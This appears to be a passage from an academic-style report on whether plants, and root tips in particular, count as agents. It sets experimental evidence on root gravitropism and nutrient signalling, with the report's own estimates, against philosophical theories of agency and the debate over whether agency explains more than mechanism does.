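Other evidence is weaker. Lee and colleagues report that when one part of a root system grows faster, another often grows more slowly, and they take this as a sign that the plant compares the two. But roots that share a limited supply of sugar would show this pattern without any comparison.

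| Scale | What it senses | What it holds steady | When the parts lose contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell in the root cap | Its own tilt | Probably its calcium level | The cell cannot turn the root |
| Root tip | Tilt, touch and moisture | Its angle to gravity | The root grows but does not steer normally |
| Whole plant | Shortages in distant roots | Nitrogen supply and leaf water, at least roughly | One part no longer makes up for a shortage in another |

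Unlike most animals, a plant can become two plants when cut in two. A severed branch can grow roots while the stump grows new shoots, so a plant that was one agent can be two a few weeks later.

### When a whole does more than its parts

Watson (2023) proposes a more demanding test in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*. He asks whether a whole has more agency than its parts, without trying to say which things are agents. This question makes sense even to someone who doubts that the parts have any agency.

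Watson starts with a ball that rolls downhill and gets stuck in a hollow, although there is lower ground beyond the next ridge. He then considers many balls, each on its own slope, linked so that one can go down only if another goes up. Some will get stuck before they reach the bottom. He calls this frustration and measures it by how many of the parts' constraints remain unresolved.

A whole has more agency than its parts if its organisation leaves them less frustrated than they would otherwise be. The whole usually has to make things worse for a while first, which Watson compares to delayed gratification. In an invented example of how this might work in a plant, the root and shoot can each be small or large, and a single number gives their combined shortage of water, minerals and sugar.

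| Root and shoot | Combined shortage |
|---|---|
| Both small | 4 |
| Only one large | 6 |
| Both large | 1 |

If the plant starts with both small and accepts only changes that immediately reduce the shortage, the shortage stays at 4. If it can tolerate a shortage of 6 for a while, it can reach 1. Random growth might also get it there, so Watson requires the detour to depend on information about the particular problem. Even a rolling ball meets this requirement slightly, because its momentum carries some information about the slope it has already rolled down and may take it over a small ridge.

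Watson's simulations suggest how a system that nobody designed could acquire the information. The parts of a network settle into a stable arrangement until an occasional shock dislodges them, and then they settle again. Each time they settle, the links between parts in matching states get slightly stronger. Good arrangements tend to be the easiest to fall into, so the network reaches them more often, and the stronger links make it more likely to reach them again. Eventually it finds better arrangements than before, including some it had never reached, without being rewarded for doing so.

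Watson also argues that the job of one part may make sense only in relation to the other parts. He describes an artificial neural network that has to output "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. One of its two middle units can detect "the first but not the second", while the other detects the reverse. Alternatively, one can detect "at least one" and the other "not both". Both versions give the right outputs, but they respond differently to half of the other possible inputs. Someone who knows only what the network has to do therefore can't work out what either unit does, or how the network will handle a new case.

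The weakness of Watson's measure is that someone first has to decide what the parts are and what goals to assign them. He suggests that cells might have the goal of surviving and reproducing, and notes that single cells do not normally form colonies of trillions that last for decades on dry land. But the cells that carry water up a tree die before they carry any. The tree may still contain far more living cells than they could have produced separately, so a total would not show that these particular cells do badly by the goal assigned to them.

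### Looking for delayed gratification in plants

Several things that plants do look like short-term sacrifices for a later gain. In many shrubs and trees, deep roots take up water that the shallow roots release into the dry topsoil at night and absorb again the next day. The water moves through the roots from wetter soil to drier soil, as it would through a wick, although the result resembles saving. Newman, Benítez and colleagues similarly argue in *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity* that a mass of cells can do new things without any of its cells having learned anything, because the mass has physical properties that a single cell lacks.

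Fromm describes a different kind of sacrifice in maize. Varieties that grow fewer side roots in dry conditions give up some of the water nearby, but their roots reach deeper soil and the plants yield more. The varieties compared have different genes, so a fixed inherited rule could explain why some grow fewer side roots.

A more promising case comes from experiments that Lee and colleagues mention. Some plants put more growth into roots where nutrients are increasing than into roots where nutrients are higher but steady. They seem to pass up the richer patch for one that may become better. However, each root could be responding only to the change in its own patch, much as a swimming bacterium compares the current concentration of food with that of a moment ago. The roots' separate responses would then be enough to explain the plant's behaviour.

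A split-root experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The researcher would give one pot the same rising supply every time and vary the supply in the other. If the roots in the first pot always grew at the same rate, they would be responding only to local conditions. If their growth depended on the supply in the second pot, the plant would be combining information from both pots.

To pass Watson's test, the plant would also have to get fewer nutrients at first, then end up with more than it could get with the signals between its roots blocked. In Tabata's nitrogen experiment, plants with a working signal did better than plants without one, which meets part of this requirement, but the experiment did not show a temporary loss. It also did not show that the plants had acquired their organisation through experience, which Watson thinks may be necessary for the ability to belong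 to the plant rather than to whatever designed or selected it.

Newman and colleagues prefer to study such questions in social amoebae because these live alone and then gather into a group, which lets researchers compare the same cells apart and together. Plant cells stay together from the start, so blocking their signals is probably the closest available substitute for this comparison.

### Genes, set points or training?

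To place a root on Levin's persuadability axis, a researcher has to find the most efficient way to change its direction of growth, for which there are three candidates.

Breeders can change how a plant's roots grow by changing its genes. Fromm describes a rice gene called *DRO1*, which affects how strongly root tips bend in response to gravity. Breeders moved a version of it from a deep-rooting variety into a shallow-rooting one through repeated crossing. The new plants grew deeper roots and yielded more in drought.

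A grower can also shift the set point in a living plant. Adding auxin or letting the soil dry out makes many roots grow more steeply, and withholding water requires almost no knowledge of statoliths or PIN proteins.

Finally, someone could try to train the root, though the failed attempt to repeat the pea experiment gives little reason to expect this to work. There is also some evidence that roots keep no lasting record of their past angles. Thomas (2017), in *A stochastic model of root gravitropism*, analysed 368 *Arabidopsis* roots after turns of different sizes. Roots at the same angle bent at about the same average rate, whether they had just been turned to that angle or were passing through it on the way down from a higher one. Thomas found no effect of past angles that lasted longer than about ten minutes.

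This also counts against the suggestion that a root 30 degrees from vertical behaves differently after a small turn than after a large one. But the measurements were very noisy, so a small effect might not have shown up. They also covered only six hours and included no training, so they don't rule out learning over several days.

Shifting the set point is the most efficient way to change a single plant, which ranks the root with the thermostat. For a million farms, changing the gene is probably more efficient, because the seed carries the change and nobody has to treat each field. The root still ranks above a clock, because the breeders' change to one gene in effect altered its default set point, and the root still steered itself downward by sensing gravity.

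The whole plant might rank higher than its root tips. If another laboratory managed to train peas, the plant would rank alongside the dog on this axis, even if each root tip remained at the thermostat's level.

### How large are a plant's goals?

Pezzulo and Levin give no figures for the cognitive light cones of plants, so the estimates below are this report's own. They are based on the states with the best evidence and measure how long the system takes to correct an error, not how long it stays alive.

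| Scale | State | Distance | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell in the root cap | Calcium level | Tens of micrometres | Minutes to hours |
| *Arabidopsis* root tip | Angle to gravity | About a millimetre | Hours |
| Young poplar stem | Straightness | Tens of centimetres | Weeks |
| Whole plant | Nitrogen supply or leaf water | Centimetres in *Arabidopsis*, metres in a tree | Hours to days |

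The poplar's goal lasts longer than the whole plant's but covers less space than the leaf-water goal does in a large tree, so neither cone is larger overall.

A long body also doesn't guarantee a large cone. Fromm reports that camphorweed on the coast of Israel grows roots more than 5 metres long. If each root tip only holds its own angle, the plant has many goals, each about a millimetre across. For the plant to have a goal 5 metres across, distant parts must work together to hold one state.

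If the time axis measures anticipation instead, most of these figures shrink. A root tip that responds to its present angle anticipates nothing. The best-supported exception is the daily clock that prepares leaves for dawn. It gives the plant a horizon of several hours, but only for an event that recurs daily.

### A K for the root tip

Chis-Ciure and Levin did not calculate K, their measure of search efficiency, for a plant, so the estimate here is also this report's own.

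The task is for a root turned 90 degrees to come within 10 degrees of vertical. The blind version is a root whose direction merely wanders. On a flat plate, it can reach the target by turning 80 degrees one way or 260 degrees the other. If D measures how fast the direction wanders, in square radians per hour, the standard equation for a random walk gives

mean blind time = 3.17 / D

Suppose the root typically strays 10 degrees in the first hour. Random changes partly cancel, so it strays 20 degrees in four hours, not 40. The blind search takes about 208 hours on average. If a real root takes 8 hours, it is 26 times as fast and K is about 1.4. If the root instead strays 20 degrees in the first hour, the blind search takes only 52 hours and K falls to 0.8.

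Eight hours is a reasonable guess for a slow root but too long for a fast one. Thomas found that the fastest roots reached the vertical less than 4 hours after being turned 90 degrees, while the slowest were still more than 60 degrees from it after 6 hours.

The wander is harder to measure because gravity normally corrects it, but Thomas's upright roots give an indirect estimate. Before anyone turned them, about half were more than 10 degrees from vertical, and a fifth were more than 20. These figures fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians.

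Wandering widens this spread and bending back narrows it. Thomas found that roots bend at a rate roughly proportional to their angle, up to about 130 degrees. If a root removes a fraction r of its tilt per hour, the two effects balance when

D = 0.26² × r

The time a root takes to go from 90 degrees to 10 is the natural logarithm of 9, divided by r, or about 2.2/r. Dividing the blind time by this return time gives

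3.17 / (0.26² × 2.2) ≈ 21

K is therefore about 1.3. Because r cancels out, the calculation doesn't require knowing how fast the root returns. A root that corrects its angle faster but shows the same spread when upright must also wander faster. Wobbles sometimes bring the real root to its target early, and including this effect raises K to about 1.4.

This estimate assumes that all of the spread comes from random wandering, but Thomas attributes much of it to waving and to a tendency to slant to one side. If these account for half the variance, K rises by 0.3.

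Weightless roots are a better guide to the null model. *Dynamics of Root-Growth in Microgravity* (Johnsson, 1996) describes cress roots photographed every hour in orbit. On average they turned neither way, and the square of their deviation grew in proportion to time, as it does in a random walk. Bizet's weightless rapeseed roots pointed in all directions after 40 hours. In a random walk, a root that strayed 10 degrees in the first hour would typically have strayed only 63 degrees after 40 hours, so either Bizet's roots wandered faster or they started out pointing in different directions.

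*Arabidopsis* roots may not follow a random walk. *Chiral and non-chiral nutations in Arabidopsis roots* distinguishes random movements from a looping movement that has a consistent direction and seems to be connected with auxin. A root that looped steadily at 10 degrees an hour would reach the target in 8 or 26 hours, depending on which way it started. The real root is only about twice as fast as the average of those times, 17 hours.

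| Blind root | Blind time | Real root | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strays 10 degrees in the first hour | 208 hours | 8 hours | 1.4 |
| Strays 10 degrees in the first hour | 208 hours | 4 hours | 1.7 |
| Strays 20 degrees in the first hour | 52 hours | 8 hours | 0.8 |
| Wander estimated from upright roots | 21 times the return time | Any | 1.3 |
| Loops steadily at 10 degrees an hour | 17 hours | 8 hours | 0.3 |

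An experimenter could settle much of this by repeating the cress experiment with *Arabidopsis* and using the weightless roots as the null model for roots of the same variety on Earth.

The root's K of 1.3 or 1.4 is close to the corrected figure for an amoeba following a chemical, but this does not make them equally capable, because the root's figure compares turning with random turning and the amoeba's compares crawling with random crawling. A test of agency in Levin's sense would also need a barrier under the turned root.

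## Would philosophers count a plant as an agent?

A bending root has a goal in the sense used so far, because it shows persistence and plasticity. Most philosophers of agency require more, but they disagree about what. Three cases help to compare their views: a thermostat, a bending root, and a dog running to its food bowl.

Levin's definition covers all three. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) define an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and add that it need not be conscious or even alive. Their examples include viruses, corporations and a household thermostat.

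### Acting for a reason

Philosophers of action usually start with a person who does something for a reason. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. If someone asks a man why he is moving a lever up and down, he may answer that he is pumping water for the house. The question doesn't apply if he is unaware that he is moving it.

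Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason must also cause the action. Suppose a woman wants fresh air and wants to call to a friend in the street. Either could be a reason for opening the window, and Davidson held that she acts on the one that causes her to open it. Anscombe did not think of reasons as causes, but many later philosophers followed Davidson, and his view became known as the standard theory. Bianchi (2025), in *Plant Actions?*, illustrates the difference between an action and a mere movement with the example of a person whose arm rises because someone else lifts it, which is not that person's action.

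By this standard, a bending root is not an agent. Statoliths and the benefits of reaching water can help explain why it bends, but neither is a reason the root has. The thermostat is not an agent either. Davidson would also have excluded the dog, because he thought only creatures with language have beliefs. Anscombe, however, found it natural to explain a cat's crouching by saying that it is stalking a bird, although the cat could never say so.

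*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which an agent models the world, compares the consequences of different actions, and selects the action that best advances its goals. The paper contrasts this with broader uses of the word, including Levin's suggestion that even memories can be agents.

Much of this disagreement with Levin is about what the word "agent" means. Davidson could have accepted that a root corrects its angle, and Levin does not claim that roots have reasons. But the definition also affects what else counts as an agent. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk argues that groups, and people combined with machines, can count as agents if agency is defined by self-maintenance, but not if it is defined by intention.

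People's everyday concepts of agency also differ. Bianchi reports a study by Medin and Garcia in which Indigenous Ngöbe people in Panama were more inclined than US university students to attribute intentional actions to plants. The students linked agency to hidden mental states, while the Ngöbe linked it to communication and interaction. This suggests that the standard theory captures only one of the concepts people use, though it doesn't show who is right about plants.

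### Could a root be mistaken?

Beliefs and intentions are about something, and beliefs can be false. The philosopher Fred Adams used this in 2018 to argue that plants don't think. According to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's *Are plants cognitive?*, he compares plants to a garage door whose sensor stops it from closing on a car. Some leaves fold when the temperature drops, but Adams thinks this involves no more thought than the door's response. His argument is about cognition, but a plant without representations would also not count as an agent under the standard theory of agency.

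Chis-Ciure and Levin list what Adams requires of a representation:

- It is about some object or situation.
- It presents that object in a particular way. Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, although they are the same man.
- It can be false.

They reply that the two-headed flatworms meet these requirements in a basic form. A treated worm's voltage pattern indicates two heads while the worm still has one, so the pattern seems to represent a body that doesn't exist yet. They add that tissues can misread such patterns and grow abnormally. This is a fair answer to the first point and perhaps the third. But they give no evidence that a worm's tissue can represent the same body in two different ways, as Lois Lane does with Superman.

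Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe the nearest case in plants. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turn during the night to face where the sun will rise, and they keep doing this for several days without any sun to follow. If someone turned the pot around one evening, the leaves would presumably face the wrong way at dawn, and it would be natural to call this a mistake.

Adams doubts that a plant's anticipation of sunrise is the right sort of anticipation, because he sees no representation of the future behind it. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that he is assuming his conclusion. An experiment can show that a plant anticipates sunrise even if no one yet knows whether a representation explains it.

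However, the possibility of error does not prove much, because even a thermostat can give a false reading. A candle under it can make it read 25 °C in a cold room. A wounded root sealed with lanolin is in a similar state, because its gas levels are those of an intact root. If false readings are enough for representation, the thermostat has representations too. Otherwise, Adams needs to say how a false belief differs from a false reading.

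It can also be unclear what a plant's internal state is about. Wheat shoots on a spinning table responded to the combined pull of gravity and the spin. They were either wrong about which way was up or right about the direction of the pull, and their behaviour fits both descriptions. One could say they were wrong, because the sensor's job is to help a shoot reach the light, but then whether the shoot makes a mistake depends on what is good for the plant.

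Segundo-Ortin and Calvo also answer the garage-door comparison by pointing out that plants combine many signals. In an experiment they describe, Li and Zhang (2008) grew *Arabidopsis* roots through ordinary gel toward a salty layer. The roots curved back up before they touched the layer, once the salt around them had risen slightly. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo admit that salt might simply override the response to gravity. Giving a garage door a second sensor that could overrule the first would not bring it any closer to thinking.

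### Who guides the movement?

Davidson himself found a problem with defining action by its causes. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire have caused the movement, but he has not acted.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a person acts only if they guide the movement while it is happening. They don't have to intervene constantly. A driver coasting downhill still guides the car if they are satisfied with its course and ready to correct it. Correction alone is not enough, because the person must be the one guiding the movement. A person's pupils adjust as the light changes, but a mechanism inside the person controls them, so the person is not acting. Frankfurt saw the same difference in a spider, which acts when it moves its own legs but not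 when a boy moves them with strings.

This account does not require reasons, so the dog qualifies easily. Tyler Burge (2010) developed a similar idea of primitive agency, meaning behaviour that belongs to the whole organism. He included the coordinated swimming of a paramecium, a single-celled organism with no brain.

A root's bending seems more like a pupil's dilation than a spider's walking. The root corrects its course, but the sensing and bending both happen near the tip, and the rest of the plant does little except supply it. The nitrogen response in split-root experiments is a better candidate for guidance by the whole plant, since signals pass through the shoot and change the behaviour of distant roots. But a person's blood sugar also depends on signals between distant organs, and we wouldn't say that the person guides it.

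Burge emphasises behaviour, which might distinguish a plant's search for nitrogen from the control of blood sugar, because growing roots explore the plant's surroundings. A critic could answer that growth is development, not behaviour. That distinction works well for a dog, which can run without growing, but a plant has few ways to move other than growing. It is therefore unclear whether a whole plant counts as an agent under guidance accounts.

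Levin allows agents inside agents, so he has less need to choose between the part and the whole. For him, the mechanism that controls the pupil could be a small agent within a larger one. Frankfurt's question about who performed the movement would remain, because two agents can share a body without both being responsible for everything it does.

### A standard of its own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, avoid both reasons and the comparison with animal movement. They set three conditions for minimal agency:

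- Individuality: the system itself produces and maintains what distinguishes it from its surroundings.
- Asymmetry: the system is an active source of its interactions with those surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by a norm, a standard of success or failure that comes from its own organisation.

They argue that even simple protocells, the chemical forerunners of living cells, can meet these conditions. The case for including a norm is that an agent's activity must be able to succeed or fail by a standard other than an observer's. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, says that agents have norms and goals, while other physical systems have only laws and equilibria.

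The thermostat fails the criteria because a factory made its parts and a householder chose its temperature. A whole plant does well on them because it grows and repairs its own surface, as the cork experiments showed, and powers its own movements. It also dies if its roots fail to find water. Florka (2025) takes a similar position in *Do Plants Have Cognition?*, granting plants a basic agency shared by all living systems but denying them cognition.

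The root tip alone is a weaker candidate than the whole plant. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) suggest imagining that a thing is removed and put back in a random place within its normal surroundings. If it can still maintain itself and reproduce, it is a candidate for having goals. Most plants and animals pass, and so do honey bee colonies. A human gene fails because it usually cannot be copied from a random place in the nucleus. Organs usually fail because someone would have to reconnect them to the body.

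A cut root tip dropped into soil would soon run out of sugar. From the 1930s, the botanist Philip White kept cut tomato root tips growing in flasks of nutrient solution, but Bourrat and Barron do not count survival that depends on such special conditions. A willow twig that falls on wet ground, though, can grow into a tree. Under their test, some parts of a plant are therefore candidates for agency in a way that no part of a dog is.

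Organisational accounts, such as that of Barandiaran and colleagues, define an organism by how its parts produce and maintain one another. Not all of them count plants as agents. *A Matter of Time* describes an argument by Arnellos and Moreno that a many-celled agent needs a regulatory centre, which a plant does not obviously have. Newman and colleagues object that this would exclude placozoans, tiny animals without a nervous system.

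In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson separate autonomy, goal-directedness and agency, which other accounts often combine. A system is autonomous if it rebuilds the structures that keep it going while it exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. It is goal-directed if it tends toward conditions in which it can survive. It is an agent only if it also uses an internal structure, which it produces and maintains itself, to adjust its behaviour to what may happen next.

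The thermostat lacks autonomy because its designers chose what it measures, what it controls and what counts as success. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose testing for autonomy by disrupting a structure and checking whether the system restores it. A root restores its gravity sensors after losing its tip, though it needs supplies from the rest of the plant.

To test for agency, a researcher would look for an internal state that helps predict the plant's actions better than its present and past conditions do. They would then disrupt that state and check whether the plant copes less well. A root that responds only to its current angle would fail this test. The mallow's leaves might pass if disrupting their internal clock made them miss the sunrise and lose light. The same plant could then show agency in its leaves but only goal-directedness in its roots. Levin uses a lower standard, since he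 counts correcting an error as minimal agency.

### Direction from outside

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, attribute goals to even more things than Levin and Resnik do, but they distinguish having a goal from being an agent. They start with the dung beetle, which travels in a straight line away from a dung pile, over stones and through grass. Its brain contains the machinery for steering, but the directional information comes from polarised light in the sky. Beetles fitted with shields that blocked their view of the sky could not navigate away from the pile.

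Babcock and McShea argue that all goal-directed behaviour depends on a larger structure that directs a smaller thing, and they call the larger structure a field. Even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it. Agency depends on how much of the directing structure lies inside the system. A swimmer who leaves the shore to escape noisy children is acting as an agent, because the swimmer's own wants direct the movement, but a swimmer carried out to sea by a current is not.

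On this view, agency comes in degrees and generally increases with the number of layers inside a system that direct smaller parts. A dog has many such layers, compared with very few in a thermostat. Babcock and McShea don't say whether roots are agents, but their theory implies a mixed answer. Gravity directs the root from outside, while the uneven distribution of auxin inside the root directs its individual cells.

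Babcock and McShea accept the surprising conclusion that a bacterium wandering aimlessly, with no food gradient to follow, has more agency than one swimming toward food, because nothing outside is directing the wandering one. By the same reasoning, a cress root wandering in orbit would have more agency than one growing downward on Earth. Levin's definition implies the opposite, since the weightless root can no longer reach its goal. Babcock and McShea are measuring independence from the surroundings, whereas Levin is interested in success at reaching a goal.

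Levin and Resnik reply that a field alone explains too little, because living material also has to interpret it. Seedlings support their point, since the root and shoot grow in opposite directions in the same gravity. But neither could orient vertically in the dark without gravity, which supports Babcock and McShea. Their theory explains where the directional information comes from, but we also need facts about the plant to explain which way each organ grows.

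Few of these authors discuss a bending root, so most of the verdicts on it below come from applying their conditions.

| Account | Thermostat | Bending root | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | No | No | Disputed |
| Guidance | No, only a mechanism | Probably not an act of the whole plant | Yes |
| Minimal agency | No | Part of an agent, the whole plant | Yes |
| *A Matter of Time* | No | Goal-directed, but no evidence of agency | Probably |
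| Field theory | Very little | Some | A great deal |
| Levin | Yes, minimal | Yes, at least minimal | Yes, much more |

### Whose goal is it?

The deepest disagreement is over whether a thermostat counts as an agent. If someone sets a thermostat to 5 °C in winter, the householder will be cold, but nothing has gone wrong for the thermostat, whereas a seedling may die if its root grows up into dry air. Richard Campbell, whose account of minimal action Bianchi describes, requires that an action can go wrong and that its outcome matters to the system. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly require a norm that belongs to the system.

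Whether someone else chose a system's goal is easy to confuse with whether failure is bad for the system. Plant breeders gave shallow-rooted rice a gene that made its roots grow deeper. The breeders chose the new root angle, but the rice still depends on its roots for water. A trainer can also teach a dog to fetch, and the dog then has that goal. So Levin is right that being designed does not rule out having real goals. But his critics can accept this and still say that failure is not bad for the thermostat.

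On the organisational account, a system with something to lose has a goal only if it also acts to avoid the loss. A sceptic could object that rust is bad for a car, yet a car has no goals. The account agrees that the car has no goals, because it does nothing to prevent or repair its rust. Similarly, a tree can freeze to death, but this does not give it the goal of warming the air around it. The thermostat is the reverse case, because it regulates the air temperature but has nothing at stake.

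The part of a plant that pursues a goal may not be what benefits from it. The root tip corrects its angle, and the whole plant's survival depends on the result. The tip would keep growing down even if the soil below had no water. A person's kidneys similarly control the composition of the blood for the benefit of the whole body. This supports describing the angle as a goal that the root tip pursues on behalf of the plant.

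Survival is also too narrow a measure of what is good for a plant. Many annual plants die soon after they produce seed, but producing seed is not a failure. Bourrat and Barron avoid this problem by counting reproduction as well as survival. Their criterion still leaves hard cases, such as a seedless banana plant that depends on growers to plant its offshoots in new fields.

### Does the lack of a sharp line matter?

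When people say that living things really care about their goals while machines only seem to, Levin asks which living things really care, and whether they include fish, single cells, or mitochondria, which produce energy in cells and were once independent organisms. He uses his hybrids of living cells and robotics to make the same argument, since nobody can say what proportion of living cells a hybrid would need to have real goals.

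He is probably right that there is no sharp line, but the difference remains. Day differs from night even though nobody can name the second when one becomes the other. Similarly, a thermostat could have no goals of its own, even if there were a long series of intermediate machines between it and a dog.

Levin's critics care about how far a system's success helps it to maintain itself, so the percentage of living cells is also the wrong thing to measure. Suppose an engineer builds a thermostat whose circuits crack in the cold, so that it has to keep the room warm to keep working. The engineer then modifies it to find its own fuel, and finally to replace its own worn parts. At some point it would have goals of its own, and people might never agree on when, but anyone could still check how the original thermostat and the final machine differ.

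Levin also argues from evolution that human goals must have developed from simpler versions, and he proposes feedback circuits such as the thermostat as the simplest. This is a good argument for taking the goals of cells seriously, but it is weaker for thermostats, which are not among a dog's ancestors. The feedback circuits in those ancestors helped keep them alive, so a dog's goals could have developed from circuits that already mattered to an organism's survival.

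Levin and Resnik also draw a line between some intelligence and none. They say a thermostat has the persistence and plasticity needed for some intelligence, and a piece of granite does not. If they can put granite at zero despite the gradual series, their critics can put the thermostat there too by using a different measure.

Levin could answer that his measure is more useful because it tells people how to control a system. Someone who wants a warmer room does not need to know whether the thermostat has anything to lose. But the difference between a thermostat and a plant matters for prediction and control, Levin's own test, when one of them is damaged. A root that loses its tip can often grow a new one, while a thermostat with its sensor cut off needs an engineer.

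## Does calling it agency explain anything that mechanism does not?

A botanist can explain how a root regrows its tip by describing hormones, proteins and dividing cells, without using the word "agency". The word could still be a useful shorthand, lead researchers to experiments they would not otherwise have tried, or name a cause that mechanistic explanations leave out. These claims need different evidence. The word is justified as shorthand if it saves time without misleading people, but agency is an extra cause only if it makes a difference that no mechanism accounts for.

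### The case against agency

DiFrisco and Gawne argue in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025) that biologists already have the explanations they need. Mechanisms explain how an organism does something, and natural selection explains why it tends to do things that help it survive and reproduce. They accept that organisms behave in goal-directed ways, but think this is only adaptation except in a few animals with complex nervous systems.

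DiFrisco and Gawne object to defining goals by persistence and plasticity. Organisms tend toward death from many starting points, yet nobody would call death their goal. Levin could answer that an agent spends energy to reach its goal, whereas organisms spend energy on staying alive. DiFrisco and Gawne also object more generally that the same behaviour fits many possible goals, and that a goal inferred only from what a system did cannot explain why the system did it. For example, saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing does not predict when healing will fail.

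This is a fair criticism of vague goals, but some goals are more precise. For example, a set point at a slanted angle predicts that a root lowered below that angle will bend up, as wheat roots did.

The corky barrier of *Arabidopsis* roots is an even better reply, because it is a case of wound healing. The root mostly leaves a wound unrepaired if it is sealed with lanolin, which we would expect if the goal were normal gas levels but not if it were unbroken cork.

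Researchers can test for a goal when they can say which quantity the system regulates. DiFrisco and Gawne would call such regulation a feedback mechanism. They could accept that roots have set points, but would deny that anyone learns more by calling the root an agent.

### Does natural selection explain the goal?

DiFrisco and Gawne warn against judging an organism's goals by what looks good for it. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon afterwards. This looks self-destructive, but biologists can tell whether it is adaptive only by checking whether such males leave more offspring.

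But past selection does not always reveal what a system is working toward now. Two-headed flatworms regrow two heads, although selection presumably never favoured having two. DiFrisco and Gawne answer cases like this by pointing to insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. That behaviour is directed at something only because selection favoured laying eggs on water. Selection could similarly explain why flatworms can regrow a head at all, but to predict how many heads the next fragment will grow, a researcher needs to know the worm's present voltage pattern.

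Ball similarly argues, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, that nobody would claim to explain vision by calling it adaptive without mentioning optics or nerves. He thinks DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival to mechanistic explanation. He sees agency as a phenomenon that mechanisms produce, like photosynthesis, which is also a single name for many molecular events.

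The comparison with photosynthesis only partly helps, because botanists agree on what photosynthesis produces and how to measure it, while biologists have no such agreement about agency. Ball hopes for a theory that would explain how organisms weigh competing goals, as when a fox decides whether to chase a hare or look after its young. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay sympathetic to the idea, concedes that no theory of agency yet supports a proper research programme.

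### Is the whole organism an extra cause?

In 2022, Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh argued that agency fills gaps left by biologists' focus on genes. According to Quanta Magazine, the gaps concern how organisms get their form, what they inherit and where new traits come from. For example, the shape of *Polygonum* seedlings depends on soil and light as well as on genes.

DiFrisco and Gawne agree that genes alone are not enough to explain an organism, but they would add the soil and the light to the mechanism. They also think that mechanisms can work from the whole to its parts as well as from the parts upward. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes channels in it, and the channels in turn change the voltage. The voltage is a property of the whole cell, and biologists study its effect on the cell's parts with ordinary experiments.

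They do see a problem in calling the organism as a whole the cause. An experimenter can destroy, move or squeeze a yeast cell, but cannot change the whole cell while leaving all its parts alone. So no experiment could show that the whole cell, rather than one of its parts or properties, produced an effect.

Tabata's nitrogen experiments fit the argument that a whole plant can have a goal without being a separate cause alongside its parts. The plant responds to a nitrogen shortage as a whole, not through any one root, but the signalling pathway that the mutants lacked explains how the response works.

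In the Quanta essay, Sultan says there is nothing "spooky" about agency, which she regards as a testable hypothesis about the results of physical processes. If so, she and Ball are not proposing an extra cause. Others make stronger claims. According to Buskell and Currie (2017), in *Forces, friction and fractionation*, Walsh wants biologists to treat organisms as the basic things in the living world and as having purposes at the most fundamental level.

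Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* argues that a scientifically legitimate concept of agency must have a place among natural causes and be indispensable for explaining something. A set point that researchers can shift with auxin arguably meets the first requirement. None of the plant experiments described so far shows that agency meets the second, because feedback, growth and signalling can explain what the plants did.

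Gilroy and Trewavas (2023), in *Agency, teleonomy and signal transduction in plant systems*, argue that plants have agency and act purposefully, with survival as the goal. Their main evidence is that plants change their form in response to hazards. They add that growing roots exchange signals with bacteria and fungi and so help create their own surroundings. They also say that some effects of a plant's experience pass to its offspring. Trewavas (2024), in *Plant intelligence dux*, counts more than 60 reports of such inheritance, with effects lasting from one to nine generations.

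These findings count against the idea that plants follow a fixed plan, which DiFrisco and Gawne do not hold. Okasha tells Quanta that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions. To show that an inherited effect serves a goal, researchers would at least have to show that it helps offspring that face the same conditions as their parents. Even then, natural selection might have favoured a simple way of passing on the effect.

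### Agency as shorthand

Bourrat and Barron point out that a full mechanistic account of the heart would fill a book, yet it is often enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood. They find this phrase acceptable even though the heart fails their own test for having goals, and using it doesn't require believing that the heart wants anything.

Their examples also show how a shorthand can mislead. Biologists once described worker bees as serving the queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her. "Roots seek nutrients" could similarly lead a reader to expect *Arabidopsis* side roots short of nitrate to grow toward the nitrogen deeper down, when they actually grow shallower. "The root holds an angle that depends on nitrate" is nearly as short and does not create that false expectation.

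A shorthand also works only if readers interpret it the same way. *What's at Stake in Debates about Plant Agency?* (2025) contrasts the language of chemistry, which biologists share, with words such as agency, purpose and intelligence, which have no agreed meaning. A reader told that a root is an agent might conclude that it maintains itself, as Sultan's definition requires, or only that it corrects errors, as a thermostat does. "Set point" and "feedback" are better shorthands for most of what roots do.

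### Does it lead to new experiments?

Levin and Resnik accept that some physical mechanism underlies every case of goal-directed activity. But they say that knowing the relevant genes and proteins was not enough to discover results such as the flatworms' altered body plans. According to them, researchers found these results by applying ideas from the study of minds to tissues.

One proposal is to judge a way of describing a system by the discoveries it leads to, although these may take decades to recognise. A quicker sign is how much control the description gives for the effort and information someone puts in. In one example, a 24-hour treatment led to a year and a half of leg regrowth.

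Gardeners have long had this kind of control over plants. They can dip a cutting in auxin powder and leave it to grow roots. This is efficient for the reason Levin gives, since the plant does most of the work. But people were rooting cuttings long before anyone knew about auxin, and nobody had to think of the cutting as an agent to discover the method.

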